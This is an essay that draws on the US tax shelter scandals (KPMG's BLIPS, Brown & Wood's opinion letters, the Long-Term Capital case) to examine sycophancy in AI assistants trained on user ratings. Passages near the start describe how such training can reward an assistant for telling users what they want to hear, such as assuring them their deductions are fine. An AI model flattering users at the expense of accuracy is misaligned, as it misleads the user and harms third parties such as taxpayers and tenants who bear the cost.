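# What the tax shelter scandals teach about AI advisors that seek user approval

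## Tax opinions, AI assistants and the people outside the conversation

Between about 1996 and 2003, some of the largest accounting and law firms in the United States sold tax shelters to corporations and wealthy individuals, along with written opinions that the shelters would probably survive a challenge in court. Specialists inside the firms sometimes doubted that they would. Clients were pleased with the shelters and opinions, but the government lost tax revenue.

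AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now give advice on tax, contracts and many other subjects, and their developers train them partly on signs that users liked an answer. Researchers use the word sycophancy for an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. How much the shelter scandals can teach about sycophancy depends on how similar the two situations are. In both, an advisor (a person, a firm or an AI system) gives advice that a client will act on, and some of the consequences affect third parties, meaning anyone other than the client, including the public as a whole.

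### Taxpayers who assess themselves

The American income tax relies on self-assessment, meaning that taxpayers calculate what they owe. *Tax Penalties and Tax Compliance* (Doran, 2009) divides the taxpayer's obligation into working out the liability, filing a return that reports it, and paying. Filing and paying are mechanical, but the law on a complicated transaction can be unclear, so taxpayers turn to lawyers and accountants for help working out the liability.

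The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, examines only some returns. *How Tax Opinions Help*, a guide for clients from the law firm Wood LLP, says that audits are rare. The system therefore depends heavily on taxpayers' honesty, as an example from Doran shows. A taxpayer understates her tax by $100,000, and if the IRS finds the error and imposes the ordinary 20% penalty, she owes $120,000. If we ignore interest and assume she cares only about money, honest reporting costs her $100,000 for certain, while understating costs her, on average, $120,000 multiplied by the chance that the IRS catches her. Understating is therefore cheaper unless that chance is above five in six, and for most taxpayers it is far lower. Yet Doran cites a government estimate of about 85% compliance, which still left a gap of $345 billion a year, and he thinks that neither fear of penalties nor social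 norms explains this rate very well.

With so few audits, the advisor is often the only expert who looks at a doubtful position before the client acts on it.

### The ladder of opinions

A tax opinion is a written judgment by a lawyer or accountant on whether a tax position would survive a challenge. *Tax Opinion Procedures and Policies* (Hall and Cummings, 2022), a presentation by two tax lawyers, says clients want opinions for comfort, for defense against penalties, to meet conditions in a contract and to satisfy securities law. It adds that an opinion can serve as a kind of insurance.

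Few tax opinions give a flat yes or no. The profession has a fixed vocabulary of confidence levels, and Hall and Cummings list five, from "reasonable basis" at the bottom to "will" at the top. The law does not attach a number to every level, but practitioners do when pressed. Rothman (2011), in *Tax Opinion Practice*, guessed at the average answer experienced tax lawyers would give, and Wood LLP's guide has its own set of numbers.

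| Level of opinion | Rothman | Wood LLP |
|---|---|---|
| Will | 90–95% or more | nearly assured |
| Should | 70–75% | about 60% |
| More likely than not | over 50% | over 50% |
| Substantial authority | 35–40% | about 40% |
| Reasonable basis | 20–30% | about one in three |

The two agree on the middle of the scale but differ on the rest. A "should" opinion might mean a 60% chance of success from one firm and 75% from another. Doran reports that both the government and the practicing bar accept a chance as low as one in five for "reasonable basis."

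Rothman gives two reasons why lawyers dislike the numbers. The numbers suggest more precision than the underlying judgment has, and nobody can check the odds against a run of results because a legal question doesn't come up repeatedly under the same conditions. A tax lawyer who keeps writing "should" may never acquire the track record that a weather forecaster soon gets from repeatedly announcing a 70% chance of rain, because most of the lawyer's positions never reach a judge.

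A "will" opinion implies no material risk of being wrong. "Should" implies real confidence but with a risk that the client ought not to ignore, though Rothman finds the word odd because it sounds like a view of what the law ought to be. Treasury regulations define "more likely than not" as a greater than 50% likelihood, but even this standard can be hard to apply. When the authorities balance almost evenly, some practitioners reason that either the position or its opposite must be more likely than not correct, so a lawyer can always write one opinion or the other. Rothman is inclined to disagree, and holds that sometimes the only available answer is "I just don't know." And if a transaction has three possible legal treatments, with chances of 30%, 30% and 40%, even the most likely one falls short of the standard.

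The two lowest levels matter because of the penalty rules. A position has substantial authority if the weight of the cases, statutes and rulings in its favor is substantial compared with the weight against it, so both sides of a question can have it at once. Reasonable basis is a lower standard, though it requires more than a "merely arguable" claim. A client who receives an opinion at either level is being told that the position will probably lose, which can be honest and lawful advice. Under the rules that The Tax Adviser describes, a paid preparer may rely on substantial authority, or on a reasonable basis if the return discloses the position. Tax shelters face the stricter test of more likely than not, so 50% was the threshold that mattered for most of the opinions in this history.

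All these percentages describe the chance of winning if the IRS challenges the position. Professional rules tell the advisor to assume an audit so that the opinion doesn't rely on the chance of avoiding one, but the client can still consider that chance. Suppose the IRS examined one such return in ten and always challenged the position. A client with a 40% chance of winning would then have only a 6% chance of losing the tax saving (a 10% chance of audit multiplied by a 60% chance of defeat), so the position could be a very good bet even if the opinion described the law accurately.

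### Planning and abusive shelters

Congress intended many tax reductions. *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, sets aside shelters that Congress enacted on purpose, such as the credit for low-income housing. An abusive tax shelter is a transaction with no real purpose except a tax benefit the law did not intend. Courts often test for this by requiring economic substance, which means the transaction must change the taxpayer's position in some real way apart from tax.

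*Internal Revenue Service* (Brostek, 2003), testimony for the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes a corporation that in 1993 started buying life insurance on 36,000 of its employees, naming itself the sole beneficiary. It borrowed against the policies at interest rates averaging 11% and deducted the interest and fees. Without the deductions, the plan would have lost several billion dollars over 60 years, because the interest and fees would have exceeded everything the policies were worth. The Tax Court found the plan a sham, and an appeals court agreed.

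Most cases are less clear, and the congressional tax staff whom Brostek quotes concede that no uniform standard separates a shelter from legitimate planning. The Subcommittee's staff looked instead at how the business worked, and saw a "bright line difference" between answering a single client's question and developing a generic product to market to many buyers. In every transaction they examined, the firm had designed the product first and then looked for buyers, rather than starting with a client's question about how to arrange a particular deal.

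This distinction does not match legality very closely. The staff accept that an abusive shelter can be custom-made for one user, and that selling a generic one was not in itself illegal. But the distinction does identify products that reverse the usual order of tax planning. Ordinarily, a client has some business to do and the advisor works out how the law treats it. With a mass-marketed product, the advisor reaches the favorable conclusion before there is a client, and if that conclusion is wrong, it is wrong for every buyer.

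### The firms and the losses

The Senate investigation centered on KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. KPMG told the Subcommittee that it had more than 500 "active tax products" but denied being a promoter, the legal term for those who design, organize or sell shelters. Between 1997 and 2001 it sold four of its products, including BLIPS, to more than 350 people and earned over $124 million from them. Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers also sold shelters. The law firm Brown & Wood, later Sidley Austin Brown & Wood, wrote supporting opinions, and by 2003 the IRS was investigating it over more than 600 letters that backed 13 products. Deutsche Bank, HVB, UBS and NatWest provided what the Subcommittee called purported loans. Wachovia first referred clients to KPMG and then began selling one of the shelters itself. The IRS's main public tool against shelters was the listed transaction,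 a type of deal that it names as potentially abusive. It had named 27 by the autumn of 2003.

The usual figure for the damage, $11 billion to $15 billion a year, comes from a contractor that the IRS hired. According to Brostek, the contractor put the average annual loss for 1993 to 1999 at between $11.6 billion and $15.1 billion. The range rose from $9.0–12.1 billion in 1993 to $14.5–18.4 billion in 1999. The total over the seven years is roughly $81 billion to $105 billion.

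Brostek called the reliability of these numbers questionable, and the Treasury, the IRS and the contractor shared his concerns. Part of the data came from IRS field managers, who reported whatever they considered abusive. The model also covered only corporations with assets above $250 million, so it missed the wealthy individuals who bought products like KPMG's. By itself, that omission suggests the total was too low, but some of the transactions the managers flagged might have held up in court. The estimate is good evidence that the losses ran to many billions of dollars a year, though the exact amount is uncertain.

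### How an AI assistant learns from ratings

Developers usually build an AI assistant in stages. The first stage produces a base model, a neural network with billions of numbers adjusted during training to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of documents. A base model contains a lot of information about tax law, but it makes a poor advisor. If a user asks "Can I deduct my home office?", it may continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

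Next, the developers collect example conversations with good answers, written by people or other AI models, and train the model to imitate them. After this stage, the model replies to a question with an answer.

The next stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to the same request, each answer receives a score (the reward signal), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A computer can often score a mathematics solution or a piece of code by checking the result. Advice can seldom be checked this way, so developers rely on judgment. Paid raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices so that it can score far more answers than people could read. Other AI models grade answers against written guidelines. Some of the signal comes from users,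 who give a thumbs-up, choose between two drafts, or keep coming back. The mix varies between companies, and they publish little about it.

Training adjusts the model based only on the scores users give. It can therefore reinforce either correct tax answers or telling users that their deductions are fine, depending on what leads users to rate an answer highly.

### Who judges the advice

A tax client is in much the same position as those users. Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* observes that no client is likely to be as happy with a "reasonable basis" opinion as with a "should" opinion, and that the professional who writes it has to balance pleasing the client with staying within the rules. The client can tell at once whether the answer is welcome, but may not find out whether it is correct until an audit years later, if ever. Someone who asks an AI assistant the same question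 and gives the answer a thumbs-up a minute later has no better information about whether it is correct.

People outside the conversation pay for a bad answer. In *Public Accountants and the Tax Shelter Industry*, a law professor's testimony to the Subcommittee, Johnson (2003) judged that two of KPMG's shelters reduced tax revenue by considerably more than the $75 million the firm earned from them in fees. Internal records support him, showing that BLIPS sales to just 169 buyers reduced federal revenue by $1.4 billion, or about $8 million per buyer. Other taxpayers had to make up the difference, but they had little reason to notice, since even the contractor's upper estimate is about $55 a year for each American. That is too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and nobody had asked these taxpayers for their view of the opinion letters.

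The third party affected by an AI assistant's answer can be the same public treasury, if the question is about a deduction, or one person, such as a tenant who receives a letter the assistant drafted for a landlord. The tenant never sees the conversation and can't rate the assistant's response.

The comparison between tax advisors and AI assistants is imperfect. A partner in an accounting firm earned money from the sale and could be ashamed of it, whereas an assistant collects no fee, and the commercial interest belongs to the company that trains it. The Subcommittee's bright line is also hard to apply to assistants. An assistant answers one person's question at a time, like an old-fashioned tax planner, but every answer comes from the same trained model, so a bias in its advice repeats across millions of users, like a flaw in a mass-produced opinion letter. And lawyers and accountants have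 always worked for clients who judge them while outsiders bear some of the consequences, yet most have never sold anything like BLIPS. That arrangement makes such a failure possible but isn't enough by itself to make advisors sell opinions they don't believe.

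## What clients bought when they paid for a favorable tax opinion

Buyers of tax shelters paid for favorable opinions because an opinion obtained beforehand could save them from a penalty if the IRS later rejected the shelter, even though the opinion had proved wrong. This made an opinion worth more to them than to a client who only wanted to know the law. KPMG's BLIPS is an example of the shelters these opinions supported.

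### How BLIPS turned a loan into a loss

KPMG sold the Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure (BLIPS) for about a year from October 1999. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations worked through an example in which a client has a $20 million gain and wants a $20 million loss to offset it.

1. The client sets up a shell company and puts in $1.4 million of cash, which is 7% of the loss he wants.
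2. A bank lends the company $50 million for seven years at 16% interest. Because this is far above the market rate, the bank also hands over $20 million up front, called the loan premium.
3. The company forms a partnership with two affiliates of Presidio, an investment firm that former KPMG tax professionals had founded. The company contributes the whole $71.4 million and the affiliates add $155,000. The partnership takes over the debt to the bank.
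4. The partnership makes a swap with the bank that brings the interest down to about the market rate. It converts most of the money into euros, with a contract to convert it back in 30 to 60 days, and places a few small bets on currencies.
5. After 60 to 180 days, the company withdraws. The partnership repays the $50 million along with a "prepayment penalty" that returns the premium, so the bank has its $70 million back.
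6. The client reports a loss of $21.4 million, adjusted for whatever the currency bets made or lost.

The premium was really more borrowing. Interest on $50 million at 16% would cost $4 million a year more than at a market rate of about 8%, and seven years of that difference had a present value of roughly $20 million. The bank paid the company in advance for the extra interest the company had promised, and a company that repaid the loan early had to give the money back.

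The tax loss depended on ignoring the obligation to give back the premium. Tax law measures a loss from the owner's basis, which is roughly what he has invested in the asset. If a partnership takes over a partner's debt, his basis in the partnership falls by the same amount. Under KPMG's theory, the $50 million loan counted as a debt for this purpose, but the obligation did not.

| | In economic terms | On KPMG's theory |
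|---|---|---|
| Client's cash | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Loan and premium | $70 million | $70 million |
| Debt on the loan | −$50 million | −$50 million |
| Obligation to return the premium | −$20 million | ignored |
| Client's investment | $1.4 million | $21.4 million |

The partners didn't divide the partnership as if the premium were the client's money. The client's company took a 90% share and Presidio's affiliates took 10%. The client's $1.4 million amounts to 90% of the partnership only if the other $70 million belonged to the bank. If the premium had been the client's money, Presidio's $155,000 would have bought less than 1%.

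In his opening remarks at the Senate hearings, Levin called the loan a sham because of its collateral terms (*Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2003). The bank required the company to keep about $70.8 million, or 101% of the loan and premium combined, in cash or liquid securities at the bank. The client could never put the borrowed money at risk, and he could have made the small currency trades without it. All 186 buyers pulled out of the arrangement before its seven years were up.

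For his $1.4 million, the client could expect to save $4 million to $9 million in tax, or 20% to 45% of the loss, depending on his tax rate. Presidio broke down the 7% for a typical deal as 1.25% for the bank, 1.25% for KPMG and 2.75% for management fees. It also budgeted 0.7%, or $140,000 in this example, for trading losses.

The legal theory was weak from the start. Johnson points out that since 1960 Treasury regulations had allowed deductions only for bona fide losses, and that an appeals court had rejected the artificial losses from a similar corporate shelter in October 1998, a year before KPMG began selling BLIPS. The IRS listed this type of transaction in 2000. KPMG then stopped selling it to new customers but, according to Johnson, kept giving favorable opinions to those who had already bought. In 2003 the Treasury issued a regulation that disallowed the loss, retroactive to October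 1999.

### What protection from penalties was worth

A taxpayer who loses to the IRS owes the tax and interest, whatever an advisor told him. An opinion can help only with the penalty, which is ordinarily 20% of the unpaid tax but rises to 40% for a gross misstatement, such as claiming a basis at least four times the correct one. The BLIPS client claimed about fifteen times his real investment. The law waives the penalty if the taxpayer had reasonable cause for the error and acted in good faith, and reasonable reliance on professional advice can satisfy both conditions. This defense is called penalty protection.

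For a client who cares only about average cost, the protection is worth

a × l × r × T

where a is the chance of an audit, l the chance of losing if audited, r the penalty rate and T the tax saved. Suppose a shelter saves $10 million in tax, the client has an 80% chance of losing if audited, and the penalty rate is 20%. With a 10% chance of an audit, the protection is worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.20 × $10 million, or $160,000. With a 50% chance, it is worth $800,000.

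Because the formula includes l, the client's chance of losing, the protection is worth more when the client's legal position is worse. Suppose an advisor correctly writes "more likely than not" for a client with a 40% chance of losing. At a 10% audit rate, the opinion is worth $80,000. If the real chance of losing is 80%, the same opinion is worth $160,000. If the position is certain to win, the opinion is worth nothing as protection. A client who was buying protection therefore had little reason to prefer an accurate advisor, as long as a court would later accept that relying on the advice had been reasonable.

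The formula assumes that an opinion always protects the client from the penalty and that a client without one always pays it. The result also depends heavily on the chance of an audit, which clients could only guess. Johnson gives an example with a 10% chance of an audit, a 20% chance that the auditor identifies the transaction and a 50% chance that the government wins in court. Together, these give the government a 1% chance of correcting the error. At those odds, protection from the penalty on $10 million of tax is worth $20,000, which is less than the price of a typical opinion letter.

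But the odds of an audit could change after the client had filed. By June 2002 the IRS had identified 186 people who had claimed BLIPS losses. If an audit becomes certain, the protection in the first example is worth $1.6 million, but the client can no longer buy it.

KPMG's salespeople openly offered protection from penalties. Another of the firm's products, SC2, on paper assigned most of a company's taxable income to a charity that would never receive the money. KPMG gave its staff prepared answers for prospective clients. If a client worried about penalties, staff were to say that KPMG's letters "should get you out of any penalties." The IRS might still argue that KPMG was the promoter and its opinions were biased. KPMG thought this risk very low, but a client who wanted more assurance could get a second opinion from an outside law firm for $25,000 to $40,000.

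Buyers who still hesitated could get actual insurance. KPMG staff named AIG and Hartford among the companies that offered it, and at least half a dozen SC2 buyers took out policies. Unlike an opinion, a policy could cover the promised tax saving as well as the penalties.

### Fraud, reassurance and sales

Some clients risked more than a 20% penalty. The civil penalty for fraud is 75% of the tax evaded, and a criminal conviction for evasion requires proof that the taxpayer acted willfully, which means he knew what the law required and deliberately violated it. A client who gave his advisor all the facts and holds a letter from a major firm saying that his position will probably succeed can argue that he did not knowingly break the law. That argument fails if he hid something or never believed the letter, but the letter still makes it harder for the government to prove what he was thinking.

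An opinion could also make an unusual transaction seem normal. A witness statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee describes an advisor who told a taxpayer that "everyone is doing this." In its sales notes for SC2, KPMG instructed staff to tell clients who found the product too good to be true that at least five groups of KPMG specialists had reviewed it, that many of those specialists had worked for the IRS, and that at least one outside law firm would also write an opinion. Two public pension funds that acted as the charity in SC2 deals told the Subcommittee that they had assumed the strategy was lawful because KPMG was reputable. Apparently neither had obtained written advice on whether SC2 complied with federal tax law.

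An opinion could help sell a shelter even if the buyer never read it. In 1997 a KPMG tax professional wrote that the law firm Brown & Wood would get a fee if staff used its name to sell one of KPMG's products, whether or not the buyer received an opinion letter.

Some clients brought their own lawyers, who had no share in the fees. In its notes, KPMG called those who objected the "John F. Brown Syndrome," after an attorney who could not get comfortable with anything about the strategy. One suggested remedy was to convince the client not to use that lawyer for the deal.

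### Brown & Wood's second opinions

A second opinion is useful because the second reader may notice what the first missed. It is most useful when the second reader works separately and doesn't profit from a particular answer. Brown & Wood met neither condition. In December 1997 Raymond Ruble, the partner who handled its shelter work, wrote that his managing partner had approved a plan to develop and market tax products jointly with KPMG and share the fees.

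In September 1999 the two firms exchanged drafts of their BLIPS letters and compared them side by side "to make sure we each cover everything the other has," as Ruble put it. The finished letters contained many nearly identical paragraphs. A client who bought both had little more evidence that BLIPS was legal than a client who bought one.

Brown & Wood wrote hundreds of letters for BLIPS and two earlier KPMG products, often changing little except the client's name. It charged at least $50,000 for each. According to one KPMG email, the BLIPS fee was 0.3% of the client's tax loss, or $60,000 on a loss of $20 million. If the firm collected $50,000 on all 186 BLIPS sales, it earned $9.3 million from them.

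Some clients never spoke to a lawyer at Brown & Wood. One man who bought a similar shelter from Ernst & Young testified that he had picked up his Brown & Wood letter at Ernst & Young's office. An Ernst & Young email from 2000 described the "great lengths" the accounting firm went to in arranging a separate engagement letter between the client and the law firm, which was "meant to make the law firm independent from us."

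The clients had all bought the same transaction and the same legal analysis should apply to each, so identical letters aren't suspicious in themselves. But penalty protection depends on each taxpayer's facts and purpose, which a lawyer who had never talked to the client could know only secondhand.

### Opinions that assumed the answer

KPMG and Brown & Wood also worked out together which representations, or statements of fact, the participants would have to make to support the letters. Every opinion needs some representations because a lawyer can't investigate everything, but they become a problem when the client represents the very thing a court would dispute. To decide whether a shelter had economic substance, a court may ask whether the client could reasonably expect a profit before tax and had some purpose besides saving tax. If the client says yes to both and the lawyer assumes this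 is true, the favorable conclusion follows almost automatically. Before BLIPS received final approval, Presidio had told KPMG that there was only a "remote" possibility of any investor making a profit.

Long-Term Capital Management, a Connecticut hedge fund whose partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, the winners of the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics, went further and told its lawyers what to assume. *Long Term Capital Holdings v. United States of America*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut in 2004, concerned preferred stock that the fund sold in 1997 for about $1.1 million while claiming a basis of $107.1 million. An offshore company called OTC had acquired the stock through a series of equipment leases. OTC exchanged the stock for a share in one of the fund's partnerships, then sold that share to the fund's managers the following year.

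CCBJ's *tax opinion not bulletproof vest*, an article for company lawyers, notes that the partnership, like most tax shelter buyers, insisted on an opinion to protect itself against civil penalties. The partnership got one from Shearman & Sterling on OTC's basis in the stock and another from King & Spalding on whether that basis carried over to the partnership. Both were "should" opinions, a level of confidence above "more likely than not."

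King & Spalding charged more than $100,000 in hourly fees plus a $400,000 premium. If the $106 million loss saved tax at a rate of 20%, a 40% penalty would have been about $8.5 million. By the formula above, the total fee was worth paying if the partners thought the chance of being audited and losing was above roughly 6%.

King & Spalding wrote in its opinion that the fund had "instructed" it to assume that both the fund and OTC had a business purpose and reasonably expected a material profit before tax. Judge Janet Bond Arterton found that the firm had made no effort to show why these assumptions were reasonable. After a trial, she concluded that the fund had no business purpose other than avoiding tax and had spent far more on the deal than it could reasonably expect to earn back.

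### Where the courts drew the line

Arterton disallowed the loss in August 2004 and upheld the 40% penalty, with a 20% penalty as the alternative. Under Treasury regulations already in force, advice didn't protect a taxpayer if it rested on unreasonable assumptions or on a representation the taxpayer knew was unlikely to be true. A client therefore couldn't establish good faith with an opinion that repeated false information he had given his lawyer.

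Arterton gave four grounds for refusing protection, and only one was the quality of the written opinion. The fund filed its return in April 1998, but King & Spalding didn't issue the written opinion until January 1999. Before filing, the fund had only oral advice, and its only record of that advice was an email its tax counsel had written to his own file the day before the return was due. She held that the fund had failed to prove either that it received the relevant advice in time or what that advice contained.

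The written opinion would not have been good enough even if it had arrived in time. King & Spalding relied on assumed facts and cited no decisions of the federal appeals court whose rulings bound the fund, although several were directly relevant.

The last ground was concealment. The fund had reported its losses on the return as "Net Unrealized Gains," which Arterton took as an attempt to keep the IRS from noticing them. There was no evidence that any partner except Scholes, who had co-written a book that covered economic substance, had ever read the opinion, though the partners had discussed the penalty protection that "should" opinions would provide.

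Eileen O'Connor, who ran the government's tax litigation, said the same day that the decision confirmed that "unreasonable legal opinions will not protect investors from monetary penalties" (Department of Justice, *Statement of Eileen J. O'Connor*, 2004).

Reasonable opinions could still protect clients. A taxpayer who received a careful opinion before filing, gave the lawyer true facts and reported the transaction openly would have had a much better defense than the fund. The law review article *Taxpayer Civil Penalty Protection* notes that the ruling against the fund's tax planning survived an appeal, and predicts that penalty protection will effectively disappear in many cases if the trend continues. Congress later ruled out protection based on opinions from some advisors with conflicts of interest.

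Courts still differed on penalties. In *Jade Trading, LLC, et al. v. U.S* (2007), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims upheld penalties on a transaction without economic substance. In *Southgate Master Fund, LLC et al. v. U.S* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas disallowed a loss for the same reason but imposed no penalties.

That uncertainty lowered an opinion's value to a buyer but didn't eliminate it. If the client in the first example, with a 10% chance of an audit, thinks a court is as likely to reject the opinion as to accept it, the protection is worth $80,000 instead of $160,000. That is still more than the $50,000 Brown & Wood charged for a standard letter.

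## How doubtful reviewers came to approve a shelter

KPMG did not sell BLIPS until its own specialists had agreed to a "more likely than not" opinion on it. Some of them wrote that they doubted the facts supported that opinion, yet the firm approved the shelter on May 19, 1999. Senate investigators obtained the reviewers' emails, which are better evidence than most later testimony because they predate any lawsuit or hearing over BLIPS.

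### A tax practice that sold products

KPMG employees told the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the firm's tax professionals mainly answered clients' questions until the second half of the 1990s. The firm then wanted them to develop and sell generic products, and it pressed them to meet revenue targets. KPMG used telemarketing to find buyers, searched its clients' confidential tax data for prospects, and pitched products to companies whose accounts it audited.

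| Product | Buyers | Period of sales | KPMG's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 80 | 1996–1999 | $17 million |
| OPIS | 111 | 1998–1999 | $28 million |
| BLIPS | 186 | October 1999–October 2000 | $53 million |
| SC2 | 58 | March 2000–September 2001 | $26 million |

The FLIP, OPIS and BLIPS shelters all produced paper losses, and each replaced the one before. By KPMG's own figures, FLIP had brought in about $4 million a year, while BLIPS brought in at least $53 million in a single year, or about $285,000 per sale. The Subcommittee had other information suggesting BLIPS earned closer to $80 million.

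KPMG might have only a short time to sell a shelter like BLIPS, because the IRS could name it a listed transaction at any time, as it did in September 2000. At the rate BLIPS eventually sold, each month of delay in approving it cost KPMG more than $4 million in revenue.

Some problems were easy to fix. SC2 was first called "S-CAEPS," pronounced "escapes." In March 2000, Mark Springer, a senior tax official, pointed out how that would look in a client's files, and KPMG changed the name.

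### The argument over BLIPS

A new product needed support from two groups at KPMG. Specialists in the Washington National Tax office judged whether the law supported it. The Department of Professional Practice, whose tax side Larry DeLap headed, decided whether the firm should take the risk. The Subcommittee traced the BLIPS decision through the participants' emails in its final report, *The Role of Professional Firms in the U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2005).

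By February 1999 the reviewers were under pressure to move quickly. They met on February 19, and most left thinking that BLIPS would not go ahead, but its supporters kept working on it.

Mark Watson, the Washington office's leading specialist in personal financial planning, set out his objections on May 4. He was satisfied that his colleagues had analyzed the technical questions properly, but uncomfortable with what he had since learned about the deal. Presidio considered a profit possible but remote. The bank could veto any investment of the borrowed money and seemed to want it back within about 60 days. Steven Rosenthal, another specialist in the office, doubted that the client had really borrowed anything for tax purposes.

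John Lanning, who headed the tax practice, wrote that he was "amazed" to hear this so late, after what he estimated was six months of work. He called the delay the opposite of "speed to market" and asked whether they should give up on the product.

On May 10 Philip Wiesner, a senior partner in the Washington office, told his colleagues that it was time to decide. He saw two main business questions: whether the opinion letter contained the right qualifications, and "Are we being paid enough to offset the risks of potential litigation." He thought KPMG should charge a lot, because the IRS would clearly regard BLIPS as a tax shelter. Jeffrey Stein, another leader of the practice, replied with a coarse one-line vote to go ahead.

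Watson reluctantly agreed because the participants would have to make additional statements of fact. KPMG approved BLIPS nine days after Wiesner's email.

Watson later calculated that a client's investment would have to earn about 240% a year to break even. Presidio's breakdown of the costs makes a figure of that size plausible. For a client who wanted a $20 million loss, the payments to the bank, KPMG and the investment managers came to $1.05 million, or three quarters of the $1.4 million he put in. Recovering those payments in 180 days would take a return of about 150% a year, and in 60 days about 450%.

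At the Senate hearings in November 2003, the witnesses disagreed about what KPMG had been selling. Watson, who had left the firm by then, described his objections. Jeffrey Eischeid, who ran KPMG's personal financial planning division, would not agree that BLIPS was mainly a way to reduce taxes, and called it an investment program. He also said in a prepared statement, which the documentary series Frontline summarized in *KPMG's Senate Testimony*, that KPMG no longer marketed strategies of this kind.

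Wiesner's own emails count against Eischeid's description. In February 2000 Wiesner pointed out that the client in each of the 66 or more deals done the year before had claimed to have independently reviewed the economics and seen a reasonable opportunity for profit. Yet as he understood it, all 66 had closed out by year-end and triggered the tax loss. He still thought KPMG could issue opinions on those deals, but he questioned whether it could keep relying on such statements in new ones, which would make up as many as 120 of the 186 sales.

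### How the objections lost their force

A review can go wrong even if every specialist does careful work on his own question. BLIPS depended on several conclusions, including that the client had really borrowed the money, that his obligation to return the premium didn't count as a debt, and that the deal had economic substance. If three conclusions are independent and each has a 75% chance of surviving in court, the chance that all three survive is about 42%. Each specialist could write a confident "should" opinion on his part while the whole product fell below "more likely than not." In practice the combined chance would be somewhat better than 42%, because the questions overlap and a judge who accepted the loan as real would be more likely to accept the rest. But somebody has to judge the combination, and Watson's email shows how a reviewer could accept his office's technical work and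 still object to the deal.

His objection was about the facts, and the firm responded by having the participants supply more of them. This changed the question he had to answer. Suppose a reviewer thinks a position has a 60% chance of winning if the client expected a profit and no chance otherwise. If only one client in ten expected a profit, the position's real chance is 6%. An opinion that assumes the client expected a profit can still put it at 60% without any legal error. The reviewer can tell himself that he has answered the legal question and that the client is responsible for the facts.

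By asking about the fee, Wiesner turned a reason to refuse into a reason to charge more. A sale was worth making for the firm if the fee exceeded the expected cost of being sued. At $285,000 a sale, KPMG could accept a 10% chance of a claim costing $2.8 million. A higher fee could compensate the firm for the risk of being wrong without making its position more likely to be right. The calculation also left out the roughly $8 million in tax that the government lost on each buyer, since KPMG didn't expect to pay it.

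Even as a business decision, it turned out badly. KPMG eventually agreed to pay $456 million (IRS, *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations*), more than three and a half times its reported revenue from all four products.

Watson also had to keep objecting to block BLIPS, whereas approving it once would end the discussion. The February meeting had seemed to end BLIPS, but it came back in the spring. After Lanning's email, the objection itself needed explaining. By May, refusing again would have meant telling colleagues that they had wasted months of work, and telling the head of the practice that he couldn't have the product he wanted.

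### Bias without corruption

A reviewer could go along with each of these steps without writing a legal conclusion he believed to be false. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most professionals who go wrong under pressure from clients don't realize it. They were trying to explain why auditors, who are supposed to check a company's accounts independently, had approved misleading ones at Enron and elsewhere. In the process they call moral seduction, the pressures build up gradually, and the professional's conclusions shift while he still feels that each one is justified.

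Their main example spans four years. In the first, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor overlooks it, partly because objecting would cast doubt on his earlier decision. In the third year he endorses a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, he and the client are covering up what they have done. The example is a hypothesis in a theoretical paper rather than an observed case, though the researchers support its parts with experiments by others.

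Several of those parts fit KPMG well. In one set of experiments that Moore and colleagues cite, people were more cautious about indulging their own biases when they had to make a proposal than when they only had to approve someone else's. The BLIPS reviewers were judging someone else's proposal. Refusing it meant immediate trouble with people they worked with every day, while the consequences of approving it were uncertain and might be years away. Moore and colleagues also expect people to reason more critically when they answer to someone whose opinion they respect but can't easily guess, but Watson and his colleagues knew exactly what Lanning wanted.

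Management can overrule an internal reviewer who is right. At Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, the Professional Standards Group was responsible for holding the firm's auditors to high standards, but senior management overruled its recommendations on Enron.

The KPMG emails fit the theory less well in one respect. Moore and colleagues warn against searching for a "smoking gun," because a person with an unconscious bias has no corrupt intention to write down. But Watson wrote down his doubts, and Wiesner acknowledged the risk of a lawsuit and asked whether the fee covered it. Both plainly knew the position was doubtful. Moral seduction may still explain how they came to see that much doubt as acceptable.

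*Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* tested the theory on eighty experienced auditors and has a similar difficulty. The auditors considered a hypothetical company in trouble and were reluctant to issue an opinion warning investors, because they feared the warning would make the company fail. The researchers called this reluctance unintentional. But an auditor could also be aware of that fear and decide to act on it, and a hypothetical scenario is a weak way to distinguish unintentional reluctance from a deliberate choice.

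### What the client's wishes do to research

Experiments on tax professionals provide more direct evidence because they can record what a person looks up. In a 1999 study, Bryan Cloyd and Brian Spilker had tax professionals search for court cases relevant to a client's problem. The professionals knew which answer the client wanted, and they concentrated on the cases that supported it. Ewing and Spilker (2021) sum up the research since then in *The Interactive Effect of Time Pressure and Client Preference* and write that this bias can lead to overly aggressive recommendations. They also note that researchers knew little about the effect of time pressure, a serious gap for anyone trying to explain BLIPS.

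Kadous, Magro and Spilker (2008), in *Do effects of client preference on accounting professionals' information search*, explain that a client's wishes can affect a recommendation in two ways. They can influence the professional's judgment directly, or influence his search for evidence and so change what he judges. The second is harder to notice. Someone who has read eight favorable cases and two unfavorable ones may weigh all ten fairly and still reach the wrong answer because he never read the other relevant cases.

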